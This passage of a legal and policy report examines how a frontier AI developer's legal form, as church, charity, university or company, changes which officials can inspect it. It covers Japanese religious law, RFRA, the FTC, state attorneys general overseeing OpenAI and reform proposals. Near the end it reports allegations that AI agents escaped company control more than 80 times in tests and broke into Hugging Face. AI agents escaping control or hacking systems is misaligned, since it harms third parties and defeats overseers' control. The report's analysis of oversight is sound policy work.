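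| | Questioning power of 1995 | Surveillance law of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups | Religious corporations suspected of certain kinds of wrongdoing | Any group that has committed indiscriminate mass murder and remains dangerous |
| Who is consulted or decides | The ministry decides after consulting an advisory council | An independent commission decides |
| Entry to premises | Only with consent | Without consent |
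| Penalty for refusal | Up to 100,000 yen | Up to a year in prison or 500,000 yen |

The 1999 law applies regardless of religious status, so a group cannot escape it by giving up its registration or claiming to be a company. But it gives officials the power to enter only after many people have died.

#### The Unification Church

The government first used its power to question a religious corporation in November 2022, nearly 27 years after parliament created that power. Four months earlier a gunman had killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. The gunman blamed Abe for supporting the Unification Church, whose demands for donations had ruined his family.

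Complaints about the Unification Church were long-standing. Mullins reports that lawyers and consumer centres received 16,575 complaints about the fundraising of religious organisations between 1987 and 1994, and that one lawyer put the church at the top of his list of about twenty problem groups. The ministry was therefore cautious about the church, as the police were about Aum, even though it already had the power it needed.

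The ministry had questioned the church seven times by July 2023. When the church left many questions unanswered, a court fined its Japanese leader 100,000 yen, then about $660. The fine was trivial, but the government could also ask a court to dissolve the church's corporation. It did so in October 2023, relying partly on the information it had gathered, and the Tokyo District Court ordered the dissolution in March 2025. The church appealed.

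Neither Japanese power suits an AI inspection very well. If a religious corporation owned the imaginary developer, the ministry could ask about the model only if it already suspected serious wrongdoing, and could not enter the data centre without permission. A fine of 100,000 yen would be trivial to an owner that had spent $333 million on training. Japan's general AI law, passed in 2025, also sets no penalties for developers that refuse to cooperate.

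### American limits on tax inquiries

Section 7611 of the Internal Revenue Code protects American churches by requiring a high-level Treasury official to approve any Internal Revenue Service (IRS) church tax inquiry. The statute defines the necessary rank by reference to the IRS's regional chiefs, but a reorganisation that began in 1998 abolished those posts. In 2009 a federal court in Minnesota refused to enforce a summons against the Living Word Christian Center because the official who had approved the inquiry was too junior.

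The IRS must then send the church two written notices at least 15 days apart and wait at least another 15 days, so the church has at least 30 days before anyone looks at its books. If the IRS does not send the second notice within 90 days of the first, the inquiry ends. Otherwise, it normally has two years to finish. Officials may examine financial records only as far as they need to determine the tax, and religious activities only as far as they need to decide whether the organisation is a church. If they break the rules, the church can have the enforcement of a summons suspended, but only until they comply.

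These protections extend to any organisation that claims to be a church, because Congress did not want officials to decide whether it was one before the safeguards applied. But the protections do not cover records that the IRS obtains from third parties such as banks. If the imaginary developer called itself a church, tax officials could still get its data-centre bills from the company that owned the data centre.

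More importantly, section 7611 concerns only tax. It would not apply to New York's new AI office, or to the Department of Energy if Congress passed the Risk Evaluation Act. Those agencies might learn little from tax records anyway, because a church's accounts can show how much it spent on chips but not whether its model can attack a power grid.

### When religious belief can defeat a law

A church would have to rely on broader religious-freedom law to resist an inspection of its AI development. The First Amendment protects the free exercise of religion, but since 1990 the Supreme Court has usually allowed laws that restrict religious practice without targeting it.

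The leading case is *Employment Division v. Smith*. Two men in Oregon lost their jobs after taking peyote, an illegal drug, in a Native American religious ceremony, and the state refused them unemployment benefits. The Court ruled for the state, holding that people must obey a law that is neutral towards religion and applies generally, even when it forbids something their religion requires.

Congress disliked the decision and passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) in 1993. Ingles (2017), in *Regulating Religious Robots*, sets out its test, which has four steps:

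1. The person making the claim shows that a sincere religious belief motivates the conduct. Courts do not ask whether the belief is true.
2. The person shows that the government has placed a substantial burden on that conduct, for example by threatening a heavy fine.
3. The government shows that it has a compelling interest, and that applying the rule to this particular person serves it.
4. The government shows that no less restrictive method would achieve its purpose.

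If the government fails either of the last two steps, the person is exempt from the rule, but everyone else must still follow it.

RFRA originally covered state laws too. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to impose it on the states, so it now limits only the federal government. State laws need only meet the easier test in *Smith*, unless a state has adopted a stricter one. Illinois has its own version of RFRA, but California and New York do not.

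#### Companies with religious owners

An organisation doesn't have to be a church to use RFRA. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Christian family that owned a chain of craft shops objected to paying for health insurance that covered certain contraceptives. Refusing could have cost the company about $475 million a year. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that RFRA protects closely held companies, which have only a few owners. It reasoned that a federal definition of "person" includes companies and that protecting a company protects its owners.

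The family won at the last step of the test because the government had already exempted religious non-profits that objected. Their insurers covered the contraceptives instead, and the Court saw no reason why the government could not arrange the same for Hobby Lobby.

A founder who controlled an AI company could in theory bring a similar claim. A developer with thousands of shareholders, or with investors of different faiths, would find it much harder to show that it had a sincere religious belief.

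### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, an American church that worships AI, in 2015, while he was working on self-driving cars at Google. Its IRS filings described a faith centred on a godhead based on AI, and its plans included funding research to help create one. American churches don't have to apply for tax exemption, but Way of the Future applied, and the IRS granted the exemption in 2017.

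The church remained small. Its 2017 budget was in the tens of thousands of dollars, which would have covered about five minutes of the imaginary developer's training run if that run took a month. Levandowski closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave its remaining funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights organisation. He had been convicted of stealing trade secrets from Google, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. By late 2023 he had revived the church, which had reportedly drawn a "couple thousand people", according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023).

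Religion Watch does not describe the church as having trained a model or refused an inspection. The church would have had little occasion to refuse one, because American officials have no general power to demand a model from anyone. But a religion whose purpose was to build an artificial god would be well placed to argue that training a model is a religious act.

### A church that trains a frontier model

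Suppose such a church owns the imaginary developer. Its members believe the model gives divine guidance. Only they may consult it, and their creed forbids outsiders to examine it. Suppose also that Congress has passed the Risk Evaluation Act and the Department of Energy demands the weights. The fine for refusing is $1 million a day.

The church would probably pass the first step of RFRA's test. Courts are reluctant to question unusual beliefs, although they can reject insincere ones. A church would have trouble showing sincerity if engineers who had never mentioned religion founded it the week after the Department's request, or if it gave commercial customers the access its creed supposedly forbade.

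The fine would be a substantial burden if handing over the weights violated the church's creed. A church that merely found the request expensive or intrusive would not have a religious objection.

At the third step, the government would have to explain why it needed to test this church's model. In 2006 the Supreme Court allowed a small religious group to use a hallucinogenic tea because the government had relied on the general importance of drug laws and offered too little evidence about that group. For a frontier model, the government would have better evidence, because the danger does not depend on who owns the model. Courts have accepted less urgent purposes as compelling, such as keeping the social security system uniform.

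The dispute would therefore be about how officials inspect the model. The government would struggle to justify demanding a copy of the weights if officials could test the model on the church's own machines. Officials might also have to leave members' conversations unread, or collect only totals from them, since members may tell an AI they consider divine things they would otherwise tell a priest. Managed access would satisfy most such objections. If the creed forbade even that, the government should still win, because it cannot measure a model's dangerous abilities without running it.

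RFRA would thus mainly change how officials inspected the church's model, not whether they could inspect it. This depends on Congress applying the same rules to other developers. If the Risk Evaluation Act exempted universities or open-source projects, the church could cite *Hobby Lobby* to ask why the government needed to inspect its model but not theirs.

#### New York's university exemption

The church would have a surprisingly good argument in New York, where the RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Under *Smith*, a state law that restricts religious practice need only be neutral and generally applicable. But in *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), which concerned pandemic limits on prayer meetings in homes, the Supreme Court said that a law fails this test if it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. Whether an activity is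 comparable depends on the risk the law is meant to address.

A frontier model poses the same risk of catastrophe whether a university or a church develops it. If a church trained its model to study scripture and published the results, the church could argue that New York exempts secular researchers from duties the state imposes on religious ones. New York could reply that religious universities get the exemption too, and that accreditation brings outside supervision that churches lack. That reply is reasonable, but accreditors check teaching and finances, not the security of model weights.

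The church would first have to show that the Act burdened its religion. That would be difficult, because large developers mainly have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and few religions forbid either. The church would have a stronger case if New York later gave officials the power to test models. A legislature can avoid the problem by basing its exemptions on something that reduces danger, such as a lower computing threshold, which would apply equally to churches and universities.

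In Illinois, the church could challenge the yearly audit under the state's religious-freedom act, with or without such an exemption. The result would probably be much the same as under federal law, since the private auditor can be bound to secrecy.

### AI systems with religious beliefs

Ingles imagines that in 2045 some American military robots adopt pacifist religious beliefs and refuse to fight, and that Congress responds by requiring manufacturers to install a "No Religion Code".

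He argues that the First Amendment could one day protect such machines, because it forbids Congress to prohibit the free exercise of religion without specifying who must be exercising it. A ban on robots of one faith would also favour some religions over others, much as a ban on human believers would. But under present law robots are not "persons", so they have no religious rights unless legislators decide to grant them.

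Until then, the rights belong to people such as the robot's programmer or owner. A programmer might say that writing code to make a robot spread Catholicism is missionary work, and an owner might compare teaching a robot to raising a child in a faith. Ingles thinks courts could accept these claims. If they did, a law that explicitly banned religious robots would probably be struck down, while a neutral law would probably be upheld. His example is a state law requiring factory robots to work seven days a week. Under *Smith*, it would bind even a Seventh-day Adventist manufacturer whose robots did not work on Saturdays.

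He adds that human survival might count as a compelling interest. He also suggests that a complete ban on religious robots would require changing the First Amendment, though this would be necessary only if courts rejected the survival argument.

An inspector would need far less than a ban, because testing what a robot can do does not stop its owner from teaching it a religion. The owner would therefore have a weak objection even on Ingles's generous reading. A claim on behalf of the model itself would also be hard to prove. Users can now get a chatbot to profess any faith, and a developer could train one to say that its religion forbids inspection. To judge whether the belief was sincere, a court would have to examine how the developer had trained the model, which is what the claim was meant to prevent.

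### How religious cases help technology companies

Technology companies can already use some protections that religious claimants have won, without professing any belief. *From Gods to Google*, a 2025 Yale Law Journal article by Aviel, Kaminski and colleagues, traces this to the Supreme Court increasingly deciding religious disputes under the guarantee of free speech, which protects every speaker equally, instead of free exercise.

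The main example is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a Christian website designer in Colorado, did not want to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. The Court treated her designs as "pure speech" and held that the state could not compel it. It did not consider whether Colorado had good enough reasons for its anti-discrimination law. Under RFRA's test, the government can at least argue that its purpose is compelling.

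Social media companies soon cited *303 Creative* in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how they moderate users' posts. A religious-liberty organisation asked the Court to reserve the strongest protection for religious speakers. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts for other reasons and did not say whether *303 Creative* covers technology companies.

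*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) bears more directly on inspection. Two charities, one of them a conservative religious law firm, objected to giving California's attorney general the names of their major donors. The Court ruled for them, although the state did not intend to publish the names. It held that such a demand can discourage people from joining a group even if only officials see the names, so the state must tailor the demand narrowly to its purpose.

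In 2024 the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the donor case to block a requirement in California's children's privacy law. Online businesses would have had to assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state in confidence. The ruling suggests that developers may be able to challenge a demand for information successfully even when the state doesn't plan to publish it. Aviel and colleagues think the Ninth Circuit misapplied the donor case, because it concerned people's freedom to associate privately rather than compelled speech.

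An AI developer could use the same argument against the risk assessments that California and New York require. It would find it harder to resist an inspector who asked for existing training logs or test results, because those demands do not make a company write its opinion, and a model has no donors who might be scared away. The donor case would be more relevant if an inspector demanded a list of a church's members, or of everyone who had used its model.

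Aviel and colleagues see two options for the Court. It can give technology companies the same protection it has given religious speakers, which would endanger many ordinary regulations, or it can create special rules for religious speakers, which would contradict its principle that the government may not favour some viewpoints. They would prefer the Court to narrow the protection for everyone. For now, an AI company that wants to resist a disclosure law has little reason to found a church, because the free-speech cases may help it without one.

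## Nonprofit developers and the agencies that oversee them

Charitable status, like church status, can change which officials oversee an American developer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, usually has no authority over a charity. But a state attorney general can ask how a charity uses its money and whether its directors serve its stated purpose, which officials rarely have grounds to ask an ordinary company. OpenAI has dealt with both the FTC and state attorneys general because it is a business that a charity controls.

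### The limit on the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by people, partnerships and corporations. Section 4 of the FTC Act counts an organisation as a corporation only if it carries on business for its own profit or its members' profit, which excludes a charity that spends its income on its purpose. In *Community Blood Bank v. FTC* (1969), a federal appeals court held that the FTC had no authority over nonprofit blood banks in Kansas City. The court looked at how they operated as well as their charters, so an organisation that calls itself a charity but passes its earnings to its founders could still fall under the FTC's authority.

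The leading case on members' profit is *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, in which Justice Souter (1999) held for the Supreme Court that the FTC's authority covers a nonprofit association that provides substantial economic benefit to its for-profit members. The FTC had objected to the nonprofit's restrictions on how its members, about 19,000 dentists, advertised. Most of the dentists were in business for themselves, and the association lobbied for them, marketed their services and arranged insurance and cheap loans for them. The law firm Wiggin and Dana summarises the test as whether the contribution to members' profits is "proximate and apparent".

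By that test, the FTC could probably investigate a nonprofit association that lobbied for AI companies and negotiated cheap computing for them. It would have more difficulty investigating a group of universities that shared a supercomputer, because the group's members are not in business for profit. The Court left open whether the FTC can regulate a nonprofit that has no for-profit members but makes a surplus or competes with ordinary companies. That question would apply to a charity that sold access to a frontier model.

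Many charities would set up a company to do the selling. The company is a separate corporation, and it meets the definition in Section 4 if it carries on business for profit, whoever owns its shares. It could argue that all its profits go to charity, but this seems a weak defence because it still earns them by trading. As with the EU's test of "commercial activity", an organisation's activities can matter more than how it describes itself.

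### What the FTC can demand

The FTC's usual tool in a consumer case is a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It gives officials no right to enter an office or to test a model on the developer's computers. A recipient can ask the Commission to narrow the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the Commission must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the recipient faces penalties only if it then defies the court. This process gives a developer the precompliance review that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act omits.

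The FTC can also send such a demand to a charity, because the statute covers any legal entity that may hold relevant information. The charity could therefore have to supply evidence about its subsidiary even if the FTC could not sue the charity itself. American courts also tend to let an agency gather evidence before proving that it has authority over the recipient, unless it plainly has none. A laboratory that claimed an exemption based on its nonprofit charter might therefore have to show where its money went. This eases the circular problem that the European Commission faces with unreleased models.

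The FTC can also order companies to file reports for a general study, without suspecting any of them of a violation. It used this power in January 2024, when it sent "compulsory orders" to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic about their investments and partnerships (O'Brien, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*, 2024).

The FTC's 2026 inquiry concerns safety. On 30 September a senior official confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands. According to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the demands cover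 safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and the FTC planned to subpoena outside organisations later.

The nonprofit limit is little help to either company because both are public benefit corporations, which are businesses that must consider the public interest as well as their shareholders. But the inquiry's focus on consumers limits what it can achieve. If a company told customers that it tested its models under strict controls, the FTC can compare that claim with the test records. The imaginary developer sells nothing and makes no promises to the public, so even if its model was dangerous, the FTC would struggle to find a consumer the developer had deceived.

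### State powers over charitable assets

American states give the attorney general the job of suing directors who misuse a charity's money. In a company, shareholders can sue, but a charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to bring a case. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

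California's law covers charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. The attorney general monitors whether they follow their founding documents and protect their assets, and can order officers and others to appear and produce financial records.

This law has its own legal-status exemptions. Churches, private universities and hospitals do not have to register with the attorney general or submit the yearly reports that other charities must file. A separate statute removes most of the attorney general's civil powers over religious corporations. If a church owned the imaginary developer, it would therefore largely avoid charity supervision in California and probably FTC oversight as well.

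| Owner of the model | FTC | California attorney general, under charity law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Yes | No |
| Charity | Usually not | Yes |
| Company that a charity controls | Yes | Indirectly, through the charity's shares and directors |
| Private nonprofit university | Usually not | Yes, but without routine reports |
| Church | Usually not | Very little |

### OpenAI's restructuring

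OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, investors put in another $6.6 billion in late 2024, which would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business.

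Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over OpenAI because it is incorporated there, and California's, Rob Bonta, because it operates there. Jennings opened her review in October 2024. She examined whether OpenAI's safety mission would take priority over investors' returns, and whether the nonprofit would keep control, receive a fair share of the business, and have access to its technology. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, who were well suited to questions about control and money.

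Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI changed its plan in 2025. The business would become a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control it. In October Jennings issued a formal statement that she did not object, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court. In return they obtained these conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
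- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which excludes shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require precautions, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

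The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company's stock. Its control depends on a special class of shares, which its board could give up.

Critics disagree about how effective the conditions are. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, welcomed the rule about directors as "a critical foundational requirement". Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The conditions only partly address his objection, because they require just two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company could also sit on its board.

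In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the deal. It cited evidence from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### What the attorneys general may still demand

OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) requires senior members of the company to be available to meet state officials every three months, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must also supply timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. Delaware also monitors the company quarterly, and Attorney General Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she would sue if she had to (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025).

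California gets stronger rights when OpenAI plans certain corporate changes. The OpenAI Foundation must give the state 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Officials can then demand any information material to their review and hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

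OpenAI could release a very dangerous model without doing any of those four things. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but not of the committee's decisions about particular models. No clause lets officials test a model or read its training logs.

The agreement preserves the attorney general's other powers. For example, he could use his charity powers to ask for the safety committee's minutes and see whether it had done its job. His decision not to object also depended on OpenAI giving him accurate information, so false information could give him grounds to reopen the matter.

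The arrangement was nearly nine months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both states then turned to compulsory demands. California served an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks. Delaware served one too, as Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

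California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about activities that endanger a community. Those laws would apply equally to a developer that had never been a charity. In June, 42 attorneys general had already used their general powers to issue a joint subpoena about OpenAI's business practices and their effect on users, according to Lyn, in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026).

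The defendants are the company and the Foundation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The FTC might have had trouble suing the Foundation, but California's competition law has no equivalent of Section 4. The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be

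80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and is asking for orders that would change how the company works. Those orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but it had made only 27 of those cases public. If that is right, officials who could question the company learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. Even so, Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit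 singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### The limit on donor lists

The donor case, *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, bears directly on this kind of supervision. California required the roughly 60,000 charities that renewed their registrations each year to name their major donors. The state said the rule helped it detect fraud, but a trial court found that investigators had hardly ever used the donor lists and that the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of these confidential lists on its website.

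The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three. Under its test, a donor-disclosure rule must be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it, though it need not be the least restrictive option. Preventing charity fraud was an important enough interest, but the state was collecting sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities to investigate a few, when it could have asked those few for their records.

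The ruling therefore still allows targeted demands for donor names. An attorney general with evidence that a foreign government was secretly paying for a nonprofit laboratory's chips could ask that laboratory who its donors were. A rule requiring every nonprofit AI group to name its donors, in case something suspicious turned up, would be much harder to defend.

### Charitable purpose and safety

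Charity law requires an organisation to use its assets for its stated purpose. Suppose the imaginary developer is a charity whose charter commits it to building powerful AI and giving it away. It pays modest salaries, spends everything else on training, and publishes a model that can attack a power grid. An attorney general might find no misuse of charitable assets. The same charity would probably break the law if it sold a harmless model cheaply to a director's brother.

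The conditions on OpenAI make safety part of the directors' duties. An attorney general could therefore ask whether the safety committee saw the results of a worrying test, or whether it allowed a model's release because a competitor was about to release one. But directors mainly owe duties of loyalty and care. If they read the evidence honestly and misjudged it, they would probably have met those duties, though the model would be just as dangerous. To show that they had ignored the evidence, the state would need people who could understand it, and charity regulators normally employ lawyers and accountants.

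The states also had unusual leverage over OpenAI because it wanted to restructure and could not easily do so while they objected. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general had the same chance to bargain with it. A new developer can avoid giving states this leverage by starting as an ordinary company.

Where an attorney general does have authority, much depends on how the charity's purpose is worded. The Business Standard article, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, points out that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission. The change probably affected no legal duty, because the California agreement ties the mission to the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and the rule about directors mentions safety separately. If a charity had no such rule and its purpose didn't mention safety, its attorney general would have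 to argue that careless development breached some other duty.

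## Proposals to change who is inspected and how

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI over safety because a charity controlled it, but no state had the same leverage over Anthropic. Some reformers would end such differences by choosing whom to inspect based on something other than a developer's legal form. Others want stronger exemptions because they think the law already burdens researchers and open-model developers too much.

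### What should trigger an inspection

The simplest reform would keep the existing computing thresholds and drop the exemptions. A church, a university and a company that each trained a model with 10^26 operations would then have the same duties, and officials would not need to learn a new measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at maths and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator must decide whether to include a failed run that engineers restarted, and whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data. If states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not another.

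A capability trigger would cover any model that can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks, whoever owns it. The federal review already uses one for closed models. But if finding a dangerous ability leads to inspection, developers have a reason not to look for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

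Legislators could instead regulate what people do with AI, but such a rule can apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. Under it, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Legislators could avoid this by regulating only a short list of developers' riskiest activities, which might include using an internal model to build its successor and testing agents that can attack computers. Such a list would have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, whether or not the models were on sale. However, legislators would have to keep updating it.

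Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on spending. Their sample text applies to any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. It covers charities as well as companies, and its duties can begin before a model exists.

However, a $1 billion threshold would not cover the imaginary developer. Its training run cost $333 million, and if its two hundred employees cost $1 million each, it spent about $533 million that year. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and a $500 million threshold would cover this developer. But any fixed threshold will leave out a growing number of dangerous models as training gets cheaper.

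### Registration for exempt developers

Kwon and Casper note that New York's registration rule helps officials identify the developers it covers. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could demand a model's weights but would first need to know which developer to ask. A legislature could require everyone who trains a model above a threshold to register, including those who claim an exemption. Registrants might have to state who owns the model, how much computing it took, who may use it and which exemption applies.

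Officials could then compare the claim with the developer's papers, contracts and customers. If the law also let them demand proof of the exemption, they would not first have to show that the developer was covered. This would ease the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. The paperwork would take a few hours, a trivial burden for anyone who can afford a frontier training run. EU legislators would have to amend Article 2 of the AI Act, because a developer outside the Act's scope has no duty to register under it.

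The best objection is that a developer willing to lie about its purpose could fail to register. Data-centre operators could report their largest customers, but that would not reveal a developer that owned its chips. Religious groups and universities might also fear that registration would lead to closer supervision. Japan's religious corporations had some reason for that fear, because the 1995 amendment that required them to file yearly documents also gave officials the power to question them.

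### When an exemption should end

The university's spin-out company probably escaped New York's law because its own training used only 2 × 10^24 operations. A transfer rule would add the computing that the university had already used:

1.2 × 10^26 + 2 × 10^24 = 1.22 × 10^26 operations.

The spin-out would then be a frontier developer from the day it took over the model. A rule that covered anyone who obtained the weights to use or sell the model would be harder to avoid than the one in New York's 2025 text.

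A similar rule could end a research exemption once a developer used its model in operations. Pistillo reads the EU Act in roughly this way, but it is hard to say when a test becomes everyday use. Legislators could choose signs an inspector can observe, such as a connection to the company's product code or 90 days of continuous use by staff. Any such cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, and some developers would stop just short of it.

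These rules could also create the problem that Bizzaro and Napolitano fear, of having to check a research model's compliance back to its origin. A university that kept no training records cannot recreate them when a company wants to buy the model. The law could require exempt developers to keep basic logs and test results from the start, but let them keep these records private while the exemption lasts. Many projects would then have to keep records though few become products, so the requirement should probably apply only to very large models.

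### Auditing the developer as a whole

Ball (2026), in *What Should Be Done*, proposes regulating the laboratory instead of each model. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was about to join OpenAI when he published the essay, though he presents the proposal as his own.

Congress would first turn the state laws on safety frameworks into federal law. A federal agency or council would then certify private auditors, much as governments license accountants. The auditors would check whether a laboratory follows its own framework and how it manages the use of AI to build better AI. Congress could require laboratories to hold an audit certificate, or reward those that do with protection in lawsuits or access to government contracts.

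This approach could catch failures that a test of one model would miss. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay more than the government, buy computing power quickly and perhaps win acceptance abroad.

He concedes that his auditors would at first only check companies against their own rules. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the laboratories are best placed to start, and that auditors would learn from experience. This is a fair defence of the first few years, but nothing in the plan guarantees that the standards will become stricter. The certifying agency could set minimum requirements for frameworks from the beginning.

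Finding auditors is also difficult. In SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, chief executive Paul Roetzer guesses that the United States has about 500 top AI researchers and asks who would audit laboratories instead of working in them. Money may be less of a problem, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But an auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, so the agency might need to assign auditors itself and charge the developers.

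A certificate would also have to show how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

Ball says the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is very close to his proposal. Private audits alone would not end legal-status exemptions, because Congress could still exempt universities or charities from an audit requirement.

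### A wider research exemption

Wernick and Meding want to move EU law in the opposite direction. They propose that the EU amend the AI Act, or issue an authoritative interpretation, to confirm that researchers may publish their systems and models. They argue that researchers should not have to wait for a colleague to fight a case through the European courts before they know the rules. Losing such a case could be expensive for a university, since the Act's largest fines reach €35 million.

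They would also give public research institutions the same support that the Act gives small companies, because both have few lawyers and administrators. A published model could carry a label such as "pre-compliant research publication" to warn users that it did not yet meet the Act's requirements. The doctoral student who built a recruitment tool could publish it and graduate. A company that later used the tool to reject applicants would have to do the compliance work. This would put the cost on the organisation that profits from the tool, and other scientists could still check the student's results.

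Wernick and Meding recognise that companies might use the same route to avoid their duties. A laboratory could upload its newest commercial model, attach a paper and call the release research. Limiting the exemption to universities would exclude companies that do real science. The EU could instead set conditions for each publication, such as requiring the developer to describe its methods in full and not to offer a paid version for a year.

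A label also does nothing to stop someone from misusing a model, which matters little for the student's recruitment tool but a great deal for a model that can be used to attack a power grid. The exemption could therefore cover only models trained with no more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Academics would still be free to publish nearly all their work.

### Lasting protection for open models

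The American exemption for open models is in an unpublished framework that officials can rewrite at any time. Congress could replace it with a statute that lets anyone publish a model's weights without a licence. Developers could then invest years in open models without worrying that the next administration would restrict them.

Ball thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few powerful organisations, including the federal government, can use frontier AI. He is not writing specifically about open models, but open weights are the surest way to keep access wide, because no company or official can later withdraw them from everyone.

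Supporters may need a statute because the Constitution might not protect them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think courts would probably let the government require approval before models are released, if the scheme had proper legal safeguards. Both favour restricting dangerous models.

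The main drawback of a permanent exemption is that it would cover future models as well as today's. If a later model could help design a pathogen, Congress would have to repeal the law before anyone published the model. Legislators could instead guarantee protection for any model no more capable than those already freely available, since one more such model adds little danger. Officials would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to test a more capable one. Open developers could reasonably object that this works only if the government makes its tests public and meets the deadline.

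A statute could also promise never to require developers to get permission to publish, but still require them to keep their safety tests and show them to officials on request.

### How chemical-weapons inspectors get access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is an example of a law that allows inspection of private sites regardless of what kind of organisation owns them. It lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1, which includes sarin, is for chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. Sites that make or use more than set amounts of the listed chemicals must declare this to their government, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors.

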